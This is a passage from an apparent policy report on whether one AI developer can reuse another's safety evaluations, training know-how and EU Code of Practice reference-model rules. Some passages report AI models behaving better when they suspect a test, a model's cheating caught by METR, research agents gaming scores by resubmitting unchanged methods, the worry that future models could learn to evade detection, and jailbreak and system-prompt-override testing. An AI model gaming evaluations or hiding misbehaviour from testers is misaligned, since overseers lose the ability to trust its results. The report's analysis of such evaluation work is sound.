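But the audit covered only the six apparent failures, so it would not have found any harmful answers that the rule had mistaken for refusals. Even if the count of one is right, the reasoning used for the 300 clean results gives an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate. The project published its raw responses and scoring scripts, so others can check the responses that the audit did not cover.

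### Errors that logs bring to light

Some of the clearest examples of such checking come from capability tests of agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one of the leaderboards Liu examined, compares agents on tasks such as changing flight bookings for simulated customers. A general-purpose agent appeared to do 13 percentage points worse than one designed for the booking test.

The grading caused the gap. The test scored a conversation only if it ended in a particular way, and the general-purpose agent often ended conversations differently. So about half of its conversations were never graded, and the leaderboard counted them as failures. When Liu graded them from the logs, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

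The logs also contained errors. To work out the correct result, the grader carried out the right actions in the same simulated booking system the agent used, and the software added those actions to the agent's record. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but its record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. If a safety test had the same fault, B could blame or credit a model for something the grader had done.

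The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings, but left the archived figures unchanged. Rescoring old logs can also introduce errors. On the other leaderboard, a rescoring command misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points. It still produced a score for each file, so a user could easily have taken the new figures as correct.

Kirgis and colleagues used logs from the same booking test to look for faults in the tasks. They found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks, including correct answers that contradicted the airline's policy. The main score was the share of tasks that an agent could be expected to complete five times out of five. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average score across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

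Reading logs after a run doesn't prevent wasted work, however. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one agent's instructions contained examples from the test. The team discovered this from the logs only after finishing the runs, and then removed the agent from its analysis.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) describes the other. Neither company tried to repeat the other's tests exactly, so the exercise is better evidence about whether different tests lead to similar conclusions than about whether a particular result repeats. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside their models,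 so the results don't show how ChatGPT or the Claude app behaves.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results agreed on some broad points. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged it, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. OpenAI also found these models easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's finding that the reasoning models did well matched OpenAI's earlier internal results.

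Comparisons between o3 and the Claude models were less consistent. In Anthropic's main test, a Claude model held more than a thousand long conversations with each model, and o3 often matched or outperformed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A second automated tester, which chose its own scenarios and favoured short exchanges, then ran 50 investigations of each model, and o3 no longer had an advantage. B's conclusion about which model was safer could therefore depend on which of the two logs it received.

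OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations. Its main score covered only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, which reflects what an attacker would care about better than an overall average does. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. But after reading many of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the gap.

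In one case, a landlord asked how to hide his discrimination against families and disabled people. Opus 4 suggested lawful ways to screen tenants, such as credit and employment checks, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. Sonnet 4 refused the same request outright and passed. OpenAI's correction is more credible because it favoured a competitor. Its staff could make the correction only because they could read the answers as well as the scores.

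Another of OpenAI's tests used conversations that its red-teamers had developed by attacking specific models. OpenAI replayed the same messages to the Claude models, which did better than o3 at following the system prompt when a user tried to override it. OpenAI cautioned that the results weren't directly comparable, because other models may have weaknesses that these conversations didn't test.

B would have the same problem if it replayed the successful jailbreaks from A's log. A good result would show that B's model resists attacks designed for A's model, but an attacker would design new ones for B's.

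### When a test misses bad behaviour

A clean log may mean only that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do, a task evaluators call elicitation. In most of its tests with tools, Anthropic used a text format it had developed for Claude instead of the tool system built into OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this format in about 6% of all conversations, often by claiming to use a tool without doing so. Bowman and colleagues thought this had little effect on the results for misuse, but it made their tests of deception harder to interpret.

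Counting refusals can't show whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. David and Gervais gave agents 30 authorised computer-security tasks. Google's Gemma 4 31B completed 0.7% of its attempts, while a version that a third party had altered to reduce refusals completed 14.0%. Neither version refused, so someone checking the original's log only for refusals would have missed the difference.

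The altered version also did better on ordinary coding tasks, so its advantage was not specific to security work. The altered version of another model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, did worse than the original, scoring 2.0% compared with 5.3%. B couldn't have predicted either change from a log of the original model.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had mentioned so often that it might be in a test that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

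If A's log includes the model's reasoning, B can count the remarks in which the model suspects it is being tested, but the count is hard to interpret. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between suspecting a test of the ability to follow formatting instructions and suspecting a test of whether the model will obey safety guidelines. The total can change while the number relevant to safety stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. B would also miss any suspicion the model never put into words.

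Safety training may make the problem worse. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Training reduced the models' covert misbehaviour but also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. If that happened with A's model, the log would overstate how safely the model behaves with real users, and B would carry the error over to its own model.

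GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly obvious, and METR took OpenAI's success in detecting it as a sign that the company would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR might become more worried if future models appeared much better behaved, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It argues that ordinary pre-release testing can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

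### How B can use A's log

A's log would still help B a great deal. B could start by testing its own model on the prompts that A's model failed or nearly failed, then add topics and languages that A had left out. It could also rescore the logged answers under its own policy before deciding whether to license the model.

Logs can also reveal behaviour that the original test didn't score. Kirgis and colleagues looked at booking tasks in which a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. If B planned to use a model for customer service, it would know to test whether its own version grants them too.

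Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not make reading logs unnecessary, because test designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent might find. People use language models to read long logs, which brings back the problem of unreliable judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that reading existing logs costs less than running more tests. They still recommend checking the judge against human labels on logs not used to develop its instructions. The Manacá case suggests also checking how often the judge gives no score.

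Getting the logs may be the larger obstacle, because developers may refuse to share them to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, or to keep test questions out of future training data. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details from the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

METR had some access of this kind to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public post. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under a similar agreement, B might be able to read A's full log while B's customers saw only a summary.

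## How much of the necessary know-how is never written down?

Nobody has measured how much of the know-how behind a model's safety behaviour is missing from its documentation. Company B needs little more than the right settings to run company A's weights, but if it trains its own model to behave like A's, it may need a good deal of know-how that A's engineers never wrote down.

The Google DeepMind team that tried midtraining on Gemini, for example, spent weeks finding practical details for itself. Asking A might save B time, but that depends on why the knowledge is missing.

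### Secret, unrecorded and inexpressible knowledge

Suppose developer B follows developer A's written recipe for safety training and gets a model that refuses far too many harmless requests. A may have kept its best training examples secret to stay ahead of competitors. A's engineers may have removed a batch of over-cautious examples without recording it. Or one of them may be able to tell from reading fifty answers that a model is becoming too cautious, without being able to explain how she knows.

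Each gap needs a different remedy. A better contract could give B the secret examples, but it wouldn't help with the discarded batch, because A's managers may not know about it either. B would learn about the batch only if A kept fuller records or let B's engineers watch the work and ask questions. No record would capture the engineer's judgement, so B would have to hire her or send people to work beside her until they had learned it.

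Only the engineer's judgement is tacit knowledge in the strict sense, though many writers use the term more loosely. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) applies it to anything scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or did not, put into words or diagrams. By that definition, the secret examples and the discarded batch are tacit too. The loose sense can make documents look more limited than they are, because A could fill both gaps by writing more down.

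### Lasers that failed when built from written instructions

The best-known evidence that documents fall short is Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. The laser suited the study because a copy either worked or it didn't. It was also fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

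Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried, some of them with unpublished reports. Each laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them.

Even personal contact often failed at first. Physicists would visit a successful laboratory, go home, build a laser that didn't work, and have to call or visit again. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why it failed, and gave up. According to Collins, the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers, so they could not tell visitors which details mattered.

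One such detail was the length of the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode, as Collins explains in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The wire had to be short. A long wire has too much inductance, meaning that it resists rapid changes in current, and the laser won't work. Visitors would see a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put such a heavy part on the bench, making the wire too long.

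But the explanation takes only a few sentences, so the importance of the wire's length could be put into words, even though it had not been recorded. Once physicists understood why the length mattered, they could have added it to the diagram. This is somewhat encouraging for B, because A could write down many such details, though A may not yet know which ones matter.

Written instructions can also call for more precision than is needed. One laboratory gave others a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes, and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossible. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that the first British group could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to the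 others.

Secrecy also explains part of the pattern. Laboratories rarely refused a visit, but some physicists answered questions without volunteering anything. One told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The early articles were written mainly to establish who had been first, so they were poor instructions for building the laser. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American group that decided to follow it still telephoned the authors first to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins did not yet know whether that laser would work.

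The study shows that these physicists needed more than the documents they had. It is weaker evidence that no document could have been enough. Collins accepts that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and Pinch (2013) questions some of Collins's examples of tacit knowledge and the conclusions he draws from them.

### Knowing how much grease to use

Collins's study of sapphire gives better evidence that some knowledge is hard to put into words. For about twenty years, a team in Moscow had reported that its sapphire crystals had very high quality factors, meaning that their vibrations died away very slowly. The team had reported values of up to 400 million, while Western laboratories had reached only about 50 million.

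Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a member of the Moscow team later spent two separate weeks in Glasgow. At the end of the second week, in June 1999, they measured a value above 100 million.

Much of what the Glasgow group learned would have fitted on a page. The visitor hung the crystals from fine silk thread instead of the group's steel piano wire. He also used a weaker vacuum for trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours the group had been spending pumping out air before each measurement.

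The right amount of grease was harder to describe, and Collins points out that there was no vocabulary for it. The Russians had already published that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, and had suggested pork fat. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. After one disappointing run, a Glasgow physicist blamed too little grease, judging by the band it had left on the crystal.

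The Glasgow group also learned patience. They had tended to accept a value once several runs agreed, but the visitor would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggests that scientists could pass on some of this in writing by reporting how many attempts a result took. They might write, for example, that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven.

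An AI company could easily do the same. Manacá's makers came close by reporting failed attempts along with their results. If B knew that A had discarded thirty versions of its safety training before finding one that worked, B would be less likely to give up after its third failed version.

### Would nuclear weapons have to be reinvented?

Knowledge that exists only in people can disappear when they retire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new designers learned from the old ones, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of just copying it.

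MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes a case in which the written information was unusually good. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. The description included a detailed diagram, and MacKenzie (1996) calls it an attempt at a comprehensive account in *Knowing Machines*. Soviet physicists set out to copy the design, and Stalin gave the work top priority. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the Soviet physicists still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original.

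But the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so those four years don't measure the missing know-how. The British case is more puzzling. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, so Britain had direct experience as well as information. Yet Britain also took longer than the original project, and its bomb ended up with a significantly different design.

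One explanation is that a few scientists could carry only a small part of what the project had learned. Los Alamos had eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. This fits the argument of Sims, a Los Alamos researcher, who replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi that weapons knowledge is spread over many specialties and changes over time instead of vanishing. If safety training is similar, A could keep its method after a senior engineer left, and B could not acquire that method by hiring her.

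MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that textbook physics would survive, and that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. They are concerned about losing the judgement of experienced designers, of whom the United States had no more than a few dozen. Those designers insisted that their work still required human judgement, even with computer programs of up to a million lines of code. Some disarmament researchers still support the argument. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

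### Relying on old tests

The United States later had to decide whether it could trust its nuclear weapons without testing them again, which is close to B's problem with A's model. In the 1980s, the American weapons laboratories argued that they could not be sure ageing weapons would work without test explosions. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer at the Livermore laboratory, publicly disagreed. *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, an Institute for Advanced Study essay by an anthropologist who did fieldwork at Livermore, describes the report Kidder wrote for Congress, in which he argued that the country could rely on experienced designers' judgement and on remanufacturing weapons as they aged.

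The government gave up test explosions in the early 1990s, but it did not fully adopt Kidder's plan to replace old weapons with identical copies of tested designs. It spent $4.5 billion a year at first, and later more than $8 billion, on powerful lasers, supercomputers and other equipment to study the weapons indirectly. Kidder criticised the result. The weapons gradually changed as the laboratories refurbished them, and the country had to trust scientists who judged that the changes did no harm.

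B faces a similar choice. If it runs A's exact weights in a matching setup, it has the kind of identical copy Kidder wanted, and A's tests still apply. If it quantizes or fine-tunes the weights, its model is more like a refurbished weapon, and somebody has to decide whether A's tests still apply. The quantization experiments showed that, for small models, good scores on other abilities aren't enough to decide this.

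In other ways, B is much better off than a weapons laboratory. A computer can copy weights exactly, whereas skilled people have to machine and assemble each new bomb, which can introduce small differences. A test explosion also destroys the weapon, but B can put thousands of harmful prompts to a model without destroying it. B therefore has less reason to rely on expert opinion about anything it could easily test.

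A training recipe can also be more complete than a circuit diagram. When A shares working code, B's computer carries out every step, including those A's engineers never thought to mention. This is probably one reason Chang and colleagues could repeat their own post-training almost perfectly.

Their repeated pretraining runs matched much less well, probably because of rounding differences, and no visit to A's offices could help B with those.

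Know-how matters more when B changes something, such as the base model. A's engineers will have adjusted their code and data to suit their own base model, and the files may not show which adjustments B should keep. B's engineers would then be in much the same position as the physicists who had the circuit diagram but didn't know which wire mattered.

The physicists also had the advantage of knowing at once when a laser didn't work, whereas B's model could pass every test and still fail on a kind of request that nobody had tried. B therefore needs judgement to choose the tests, even though they are easy to run.

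### What people inside AI companies know

The public evidence about know-how in AI companies comes mostly from people's impressions. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety group Redwood Research, includes a numerical estimate. Buck guesses that access to one frontier company's private information would be about as useful as knowing today what outsiders will know in 2.5 months. Company staff gave a similar median estimate when Buck consulted them, but Buck is not very sure of the figure.

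The estimate is for a researcher who already hears a lot from friends in the industry, and it covers everything that might help make AI go well. It doesn't mean that B could reproduce A's safety training in 2.5 months.

Buck's account of what insiders know is more useful to B than the number. Buck thinks insiders' most important advantage is knowing much more than outsiders about how their company trains its current models to behave well, which problems come up, and how the company deals with them. The main example is character training.

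Another example is how companies combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. This could matter a great deal to B, because its own reinforcement learning could weaken the refusals, as happened in Lu and colleagues' small models. A recipe that covers only the safety training would not help B prevent that.

Some of the necessary know-how may come from research that companies never publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. Its author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research to themselves, but is much less sure why.

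People who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of how much of its safety work it published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that the company did not publish most of it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it published most of its work on threats to human survival. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a company that concentrated on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. Work on those risks is also closer to the refusals that B wants to reproduce. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to threats to human survival.

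The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind delayed publication of some generative AI papers by six months. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, though one said that teams weighed the value of publishing against the effort. These accounts come from a handful of people and mostly date from 2025 or earlier, so company policies may have changed since.

A company might keep its knowledge secret because it wants to be known as the only safe one, or because it doesn't want to publicise a problem it hasn't solved. But the author thinks ordinary reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work. Teams are too busy to write everything up, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper, even if together they make a real difference.

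If that is right, B could have contractual access to all of A's secrets and still miss much of what it needs, because A may never have written it down. The contract would also have to give B time with A's engineers. None of these accounts shows how much of their knowledge the engineers would still find hard to put into words.

### How far can published methods go?

Buck also argues that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce" in algorithms and model architecture, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. But the post adds that many open-weight developers probably trained their models on the answers of stronger ones. Such a model could perform well even if its developers knew much less than the leading companies.

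This argument is about how capable the models are, so it does not contradict Buck's view that insiders know much more about safety training. Two equally capable models can refuse very different requests. A more direct test of the value of private know-how would be to give someone only published safety methods and see how much they could improve a model's behaviour.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran something close to that test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with the user.

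For each kind of behaviour, a group of agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents then proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores from a separate program. They shared their results and built on one another's code for up to 48 hours. They could not use test questions as training data or copy a stronger model's answers.

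The score for each test was the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one that the new method closed. If a model improves from 60% to 80%, for example, it has closed half of the gap. If it improves from 50% to 55% on a second test, it has closed a tenth. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean:

√(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.22

An ordinary average would be 0.30. The geometric mean is lower because uneven progress reduces it, and it falls to zero if a method fails to improve the model on even one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

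For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for a follow-up worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when Chen and colleagues examined which parts of the system mattered for sycophancy, even the full version closed less than 30% of the gap.

Published research influenced what the agents tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on earlier published work. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey, the share of the gap that the agents closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although the researchers ran each version only once.

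### Were the human experts any help?

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven behaviours, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try a method, see the score and improve it, while the human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably contributed to it.

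In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human proposal as a starting point. Across 30 runs, these agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. The written ideas therefore gave the agents little help, but the experiment did not test whether working with the experts would have helped more. The agents received only what the experts had written down, so an expert who could look at a disappointing result and suspect the training data had no chance to say so.

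Each of the agents' attempts began in a fresh session, so an agent could learn from earlier attempts only through its notes, the shared forum and the saved code. These written records were enough for steady progress, without the personal contact that the laser builders needed. However, much of the agents' skill at training models is presumably stored in Claude's weights, which nobody can read as a set of instructions. B could still use that skill without understanding it, at a cost that Chen and colleagues put at roughly $4 an hour for each agent.

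The agents also had to write a short paper on each method before they saw its results. A second Claude model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat it. A could use the same procedure to find gaps in its own recipe. The comparison would catch a missing training setting, but probably not a batch of examples deleted by hand.

### Know-how or repeated testing?

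The experiment closest to B's situation used a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

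This suggests that B could reproduce much of the safety behaviour without A's private methods. But the early version had already received some training with alignment-related data. The audit covered only the ten behaviours that the agent was trying to improve, so the full training may have had benefits that the audit didn't measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and nobody has yet reported whether an outside company could get the same result.

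The agents also needed a great deal of testing. They proposed 1,601 methods and used the scores to decide what to try next. In effect, they used repeated testing where a person might have used experience. If B took this approach because A's recipe was incomplete, it would do far more testing than if it checked a copy of A's model.

With so many attempts, some good scores will be due to luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. B would therefore need one set of tests to guide the search and another to check the best-scoring method. Choosing the tests also takes skill. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, and people had to choose and validate the benchmarks.

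Even a successful search might not reproduce A's safety behaviour, because the agents tried to raise scores, not to make one model fail on the same prompts as another. B could ask agents to match the answers in A's evaluation log prompt by prompt, but Chen and colleagues didn't try this.

They also point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. A's engineers may have seen such a failure once or twice during training and still remember what they changed to stop it, but B would have to ask them to find out.

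## When do rules let one model's assessment stand in for another's?

Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer releasing a new AI model can skip some outside testing and reporting if the model is no riskier than one already accepted. The developer must still assess the new model.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters explain that the Act presumes a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

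Most companies in B's position are far below that threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each of the 1-billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues compared took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations to pretrain, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

The chapter also covers only what it calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced capabilities. Developers must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; people losing control of a model; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The 2% failure rate in A's safety report would matter here only if those failures could contribute to harm on that scale.

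### What a full assessment produces

Before release, a developer must identify the systemic risks, describe how each could arise, test the model, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and reassess the model. Testers must be as skilled as likely attackers. If the decision depends on a safeguard, they must also test whether it survives jailbreaks or hostile fine-tuning. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

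The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report covers much of what B would want to know about A's model:

- a general account of the architecture, the training method and data, and the versions on offer
- the behavioural specification, including how the model should rank conflicting principles, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt
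- the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all the evaluation results that bear on the risks, with the tasks, scoring and methods used to draw out the model's abilities
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations, along with any available reports from outside evaluators

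Five samples show what a test looked like but are too few to check its result. If A's model failed on 2% of the prompts, five random samples would include a failure only about 10% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must include any individual test runs that strongly influenced its view of a risk.

B has no general right to see the report. A may have to publish a summary, but the full version goes to the AI Office, so B would need A to agree to share it.

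### Which model can serve as the reference?

Appendix 2 of the chapter calls the already accepted model a "safe reference model". A developer can use one only if it meets three conditions.

The model must either have completed the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025.

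The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes a developer has this for its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. Without that access, B could still argue that it knew enough about A's model, but it would have to allow for what it didn't know.

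METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shortens this condition to having access to "weights and training details". That could be too little, because under the Code evaluators may also need past test results and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, which A might not share even if it had published the finished weights.

Finally, there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A serious incident after release could be such a reason.

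### When is the new model similar enough?

The new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests against the reference.

The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. Suppose the reference model only answers questions, while the new one can also operate laboratory equipment. The new model could fail to meet this requirement even if it had less knowledge of biology.

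The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially raise the risk.

The models must also have no known differences, including in their tendencies and safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

The benchmark test provides little information about refusals. METR's template treats it as a test of capability, which makes sense for risks such as bioweapons, because a model with less knowledge can usually give an attacker less help. But the developer has to catch any difference in refusals under the heading of known differences, and it may not know about one it hasn't looked for. Its own adversarial tests should reveal a large difference if they are thorough.

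Developers decide separately for each risk whether a model qualifies, so it may qualify on cyberattack risk but not on manipulation. They also have to compare specific versions, because the Code treats versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as distinct for this purpose. If A assessed its hosted model with a filter in place, B couldn't assume the result covered the weights without the filter.

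For uncertain evidence, the Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but gives no number. Suppose the reference model and the new model each answer 40% of a 200-question benchmark correctly. If the questions are a random sample and the two results are independent, the new model's true score could still be about 8 points higher than the reference model's, at 95% confidence. Using the same questions for both models would probably reduce this uncertainty, but a developer could easily take a weak test's failure to find a difference as evidence that the models are similar.

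### What the developer can skip

| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| A new Model Report every six months for a developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
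| A public summary of the Model Report | Not required |
| Identifying risks and running the developer's own evaluations | Still required |
| A Model Report for the AI Office | Still required, with a justification of the comparison |
| Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents | Still required |

Some readers interpret the exemption more broadly. METR's template would let a developer run lighter evaluations that only confirm the model stays within established limits, but METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code. The Code mentions "reduced" parts of the assessment, but none of its specific exemptions removes the developer's own evaluations. How far a developer may shorten them is debatable.

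If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or to complete everything the exemption let it skip. Other duties continue in the meantime. A developer that no longer considers its own model's risks acceptable must act, if necessary by withdrawing the model.

A serious incident involving a similar model can also require the developer to update its Model Report. If B relied on A's model, B might be slow to hear of such an incident, because A would report it to the authorities and not to B. Under the Code, developers should watch the news, research papers and incident databases for such information.

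### A smaller model from the same developer

Suppose developer A completes the full assessment of a large model, then releases a smaller one with similar training and the same filters. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, says the rule is meant for this kind of case. Campos imagines a developer training Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of the work will go into Opus.

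The rules would probably let A use its larger model's assessment of bioweapon and cyberattack risks for its smaller model if the smaller one scored lower on every relevant benchmark. A knows both models well and has test results for the larger one.

The case could be harder to make for manipulation. The smaller model might be cheap enough to reach ten times as many people, and the Code lists the number of users among the sources of systemic risk. A would need to explain why the wider reach didn't outweigh the model's weaker ability to persuade. If it couldn't, it would have to arrange an external evaluation for manipulation, even though it could skip one for the other two risks.

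The comparison could also fail if A let anyone download the smaller model but kept the larger one on its own servers. A's assessment of the larger model would still be useful evidence of how much the smaller, less capable model could do, but not of how well the smaller model's safeguards would hold once users could alter it.

### An adapted open-weight model

Suppose B downloads A's weights and fine-tunes them. B first has to work out whether the chapter applies to it, because the Act places these duties on the "provider" of a model, and not everyone who changes a model becomes one.

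The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that a modifier's duties should be limited to the extent of its changes and are expected to apply only in clearly specified cases. The Commission promised guidance on the question when it published the draft. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, under which a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

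If A's model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, B would need more than 10²⁵ to exceed the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and Fraser and colleagues weakened small models' refusals with fewer than 15,000 examples. B could therefore change how its model refuses without taking on any duties under this chapter. The rules instead depend on A to plan for such changes, since A's safeguards must be robust to fine-tuning attacks, given how A releases the model.

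If B did cross the threshold, it would need a suitable reference model. A model released after 10 July 2025 qualifies only if the AI Office has received its Model Report. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list Meta or Moonshot AI, which both make open-weight models, as signatories, so their newer models may have no such report. Even with a qualifying model, B would have the weights but might lack the other information needed for a full assessment.

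A loss of refusals may or may not materially raise the risk, depending on how A justified its release. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b already allowed for hostile fine-tuning, so weaker refusals alone would add little to the risk OpenAI had considered. If A's case for release depended on the refusals, losing them could disqualify B's model. New knowledge could disqualify the model in either case, for instance if B had trained it on a large collection of chemistry research.

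### A rebuild from a published recipe

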